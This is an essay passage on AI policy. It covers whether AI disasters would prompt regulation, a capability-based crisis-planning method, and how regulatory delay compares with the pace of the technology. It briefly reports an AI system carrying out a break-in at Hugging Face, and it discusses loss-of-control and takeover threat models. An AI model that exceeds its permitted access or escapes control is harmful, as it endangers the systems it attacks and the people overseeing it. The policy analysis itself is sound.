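Many people expect stronger rules only after an AI disaster that falls short of catastrophe. The essay that stressed public backlash, discussed with the nuclear accidents, lists seven other conditions for such a disaster to lead to effective action. The disaster must be likely, and it must happen early enough for governments to respond. People must feel its effects, experience them as sudden, be surprised enough to rethink their beliefs, and blame AI. Someone must also have a workable policy ready, which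 depends more on campaigners and officials than on the disaster itself.

The reaction to a cyberattack depends partly on the effects people feel. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession took much notice. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the pipeline's controls. Drivers still queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. People may also react less when incidents are repeated. Police drones and armed ground robots each came into use in small steps, none of which caused a worldwide outcry.

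By these standards, the break-in at Hugging Face was a weak warning. It was sudden, the responsible company admitted that its AI had done it, and bills were available, but hardly anyone outside the industry felt any effect. It led to an accord, several investigations and a lawsuit, which is roughly what one would expect from these criteria. The criteria fit the ozone hole less well, because it was neither sudden nor something people could feel, yet it led to binding cuts.

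People may also learn the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, published by If Anyone Builds It as a companion to a book that argues for halting superintelligence research, points out that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would have to come from a weaker system, and companies could then say that the danger was misuse, or that the system had not been intelligent enough. If people have not prepared for a shock, it may benefit whoever already has a plan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials who had long wanted to remove Iraq's government used the moment to do so, though Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks.

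The contrary view is that governments can act without a disaster, and that writers who expect them to wait use the wrong reference class. In other industries, politicians could usually wait for the first accident without risking their own lives, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. If leaders understand this, the argument goes, they will treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. Job losses could also create political pressure, and concern about AI has been growing for years without a catastrophe.

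Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for this view, since governments grasped what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one. The precedent is mixed, because those governments also raced to build the bomb and later took large risks over Cuba. The events of 2026 support the view better. The June order followed an announcement about what a model could do, not an accident, which suggests that a convincing demonstration can sometimes prompt a response before any harm occurs. But some readers of the argument doubted that logic would be enough, because most beliefs of this kind change through vivid experience. One of them suggested realistic fictional scenarios as a safer way to provide that experience.

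### Preparing without predicting the crisis

Officials could also prepare for many possible crises instead of trying to guess which one will come. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments list what they would need to be able to do in each, then build the abilities that are useful most often or that nothing else can replace. Defence and flood planners already work this way.

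The main example of the alternative comes from Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the national list of risks from 2008 to 2020. Officials prepared for one, but their plans did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Britain's current national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. These limits could exclude new dangers from AI.

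In the first of the method's three steps, planners write scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks, and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight possible combinations. They want variety because a list of the most familiar dangers produces lopsided plans. For example, of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 involved terrorism.

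A capability here means an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters decide whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. A cautious government could count the scenarios in which a capability applies, with an effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of no more than 2. Another could count only those in which the effectiveness is 3. In a pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing deployed models.

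Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Mobilising institutions may also score well because it is general enough to help with nearly anything. The method still involves some prediction, since counting scenarios equally is itself a choice of weights. Adding five similar cyberattacks to the list, for example, would make defences against cyberattacks look more valuable. People can dispute which scenarios belong on the list, as they dispute which reference class to use, but planners can at least publish the features they used to build it.

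One result bears directly on muddling through. Some scenarios involving loss of control needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. Suppose that a government has a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, independently of the others. The chance that it has all 12 is

0.9^12 = 0.28.

A government that is good at almost everything could therefore still fail about seven times in ten. Partial and improvised responses work well when each measure reduces the harm a little, but not when a single gap is enough to allow all of it.

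### A typical delay may be too long

A forecaster could be right about all of this and still make people feel safer than they are, because the usual delay in institutions' responses is more dangerous when the technology moves faster.

The argument becomes clearer with two waiting times. Let *R* be the average wait for adequate rules and *H* the average wait for a catastrophe that those rules would have prevented. If each arrives at a constant rate, independently of the other, the chance that the rules come first is

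H/(H + R).

In an invented example with *R* at 5 years and *H* at 45, the rules come first 90 per cent of the time. If *H* falls to 5 years, they come first half the time, and if it falls to 1 year, only 17 per cent of the time. The institutions are equally quick in all three cases, so their past record cannot show which case applies. The cases differ only in *H*, which is a judgement about the technology.

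Under the SAFE AI Act's ordinary timetable, most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in July 2027, which would be quick, those measures would begin in January 2029, about 30 months after the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, AI could complete tasks about 20 times as long as at the time of the break-in if task length doubles every seven months, or about 180 times as long if it doubles every four.

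Progress may be slower than assumed here, or its effects may spread slowly through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Governments also act faster under emergency powers than through ordinary rules, as the directive to Anthropic showed. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt models almost immediately. A warning that did limited damage could also shorten *R*, but the formula omits this effect because it treats the two waits as independent.

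Emergency powers shorten the wait only if officials know when to use them. In July neither OpenAI nor the government stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach three months late. This is why Winter and Bullock of LawAI recommend "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that building this capacity takes years. If the technology is many decades away, governments have less reason to hurry, but they would still lose little by requiring companies to report break-ins promptly.
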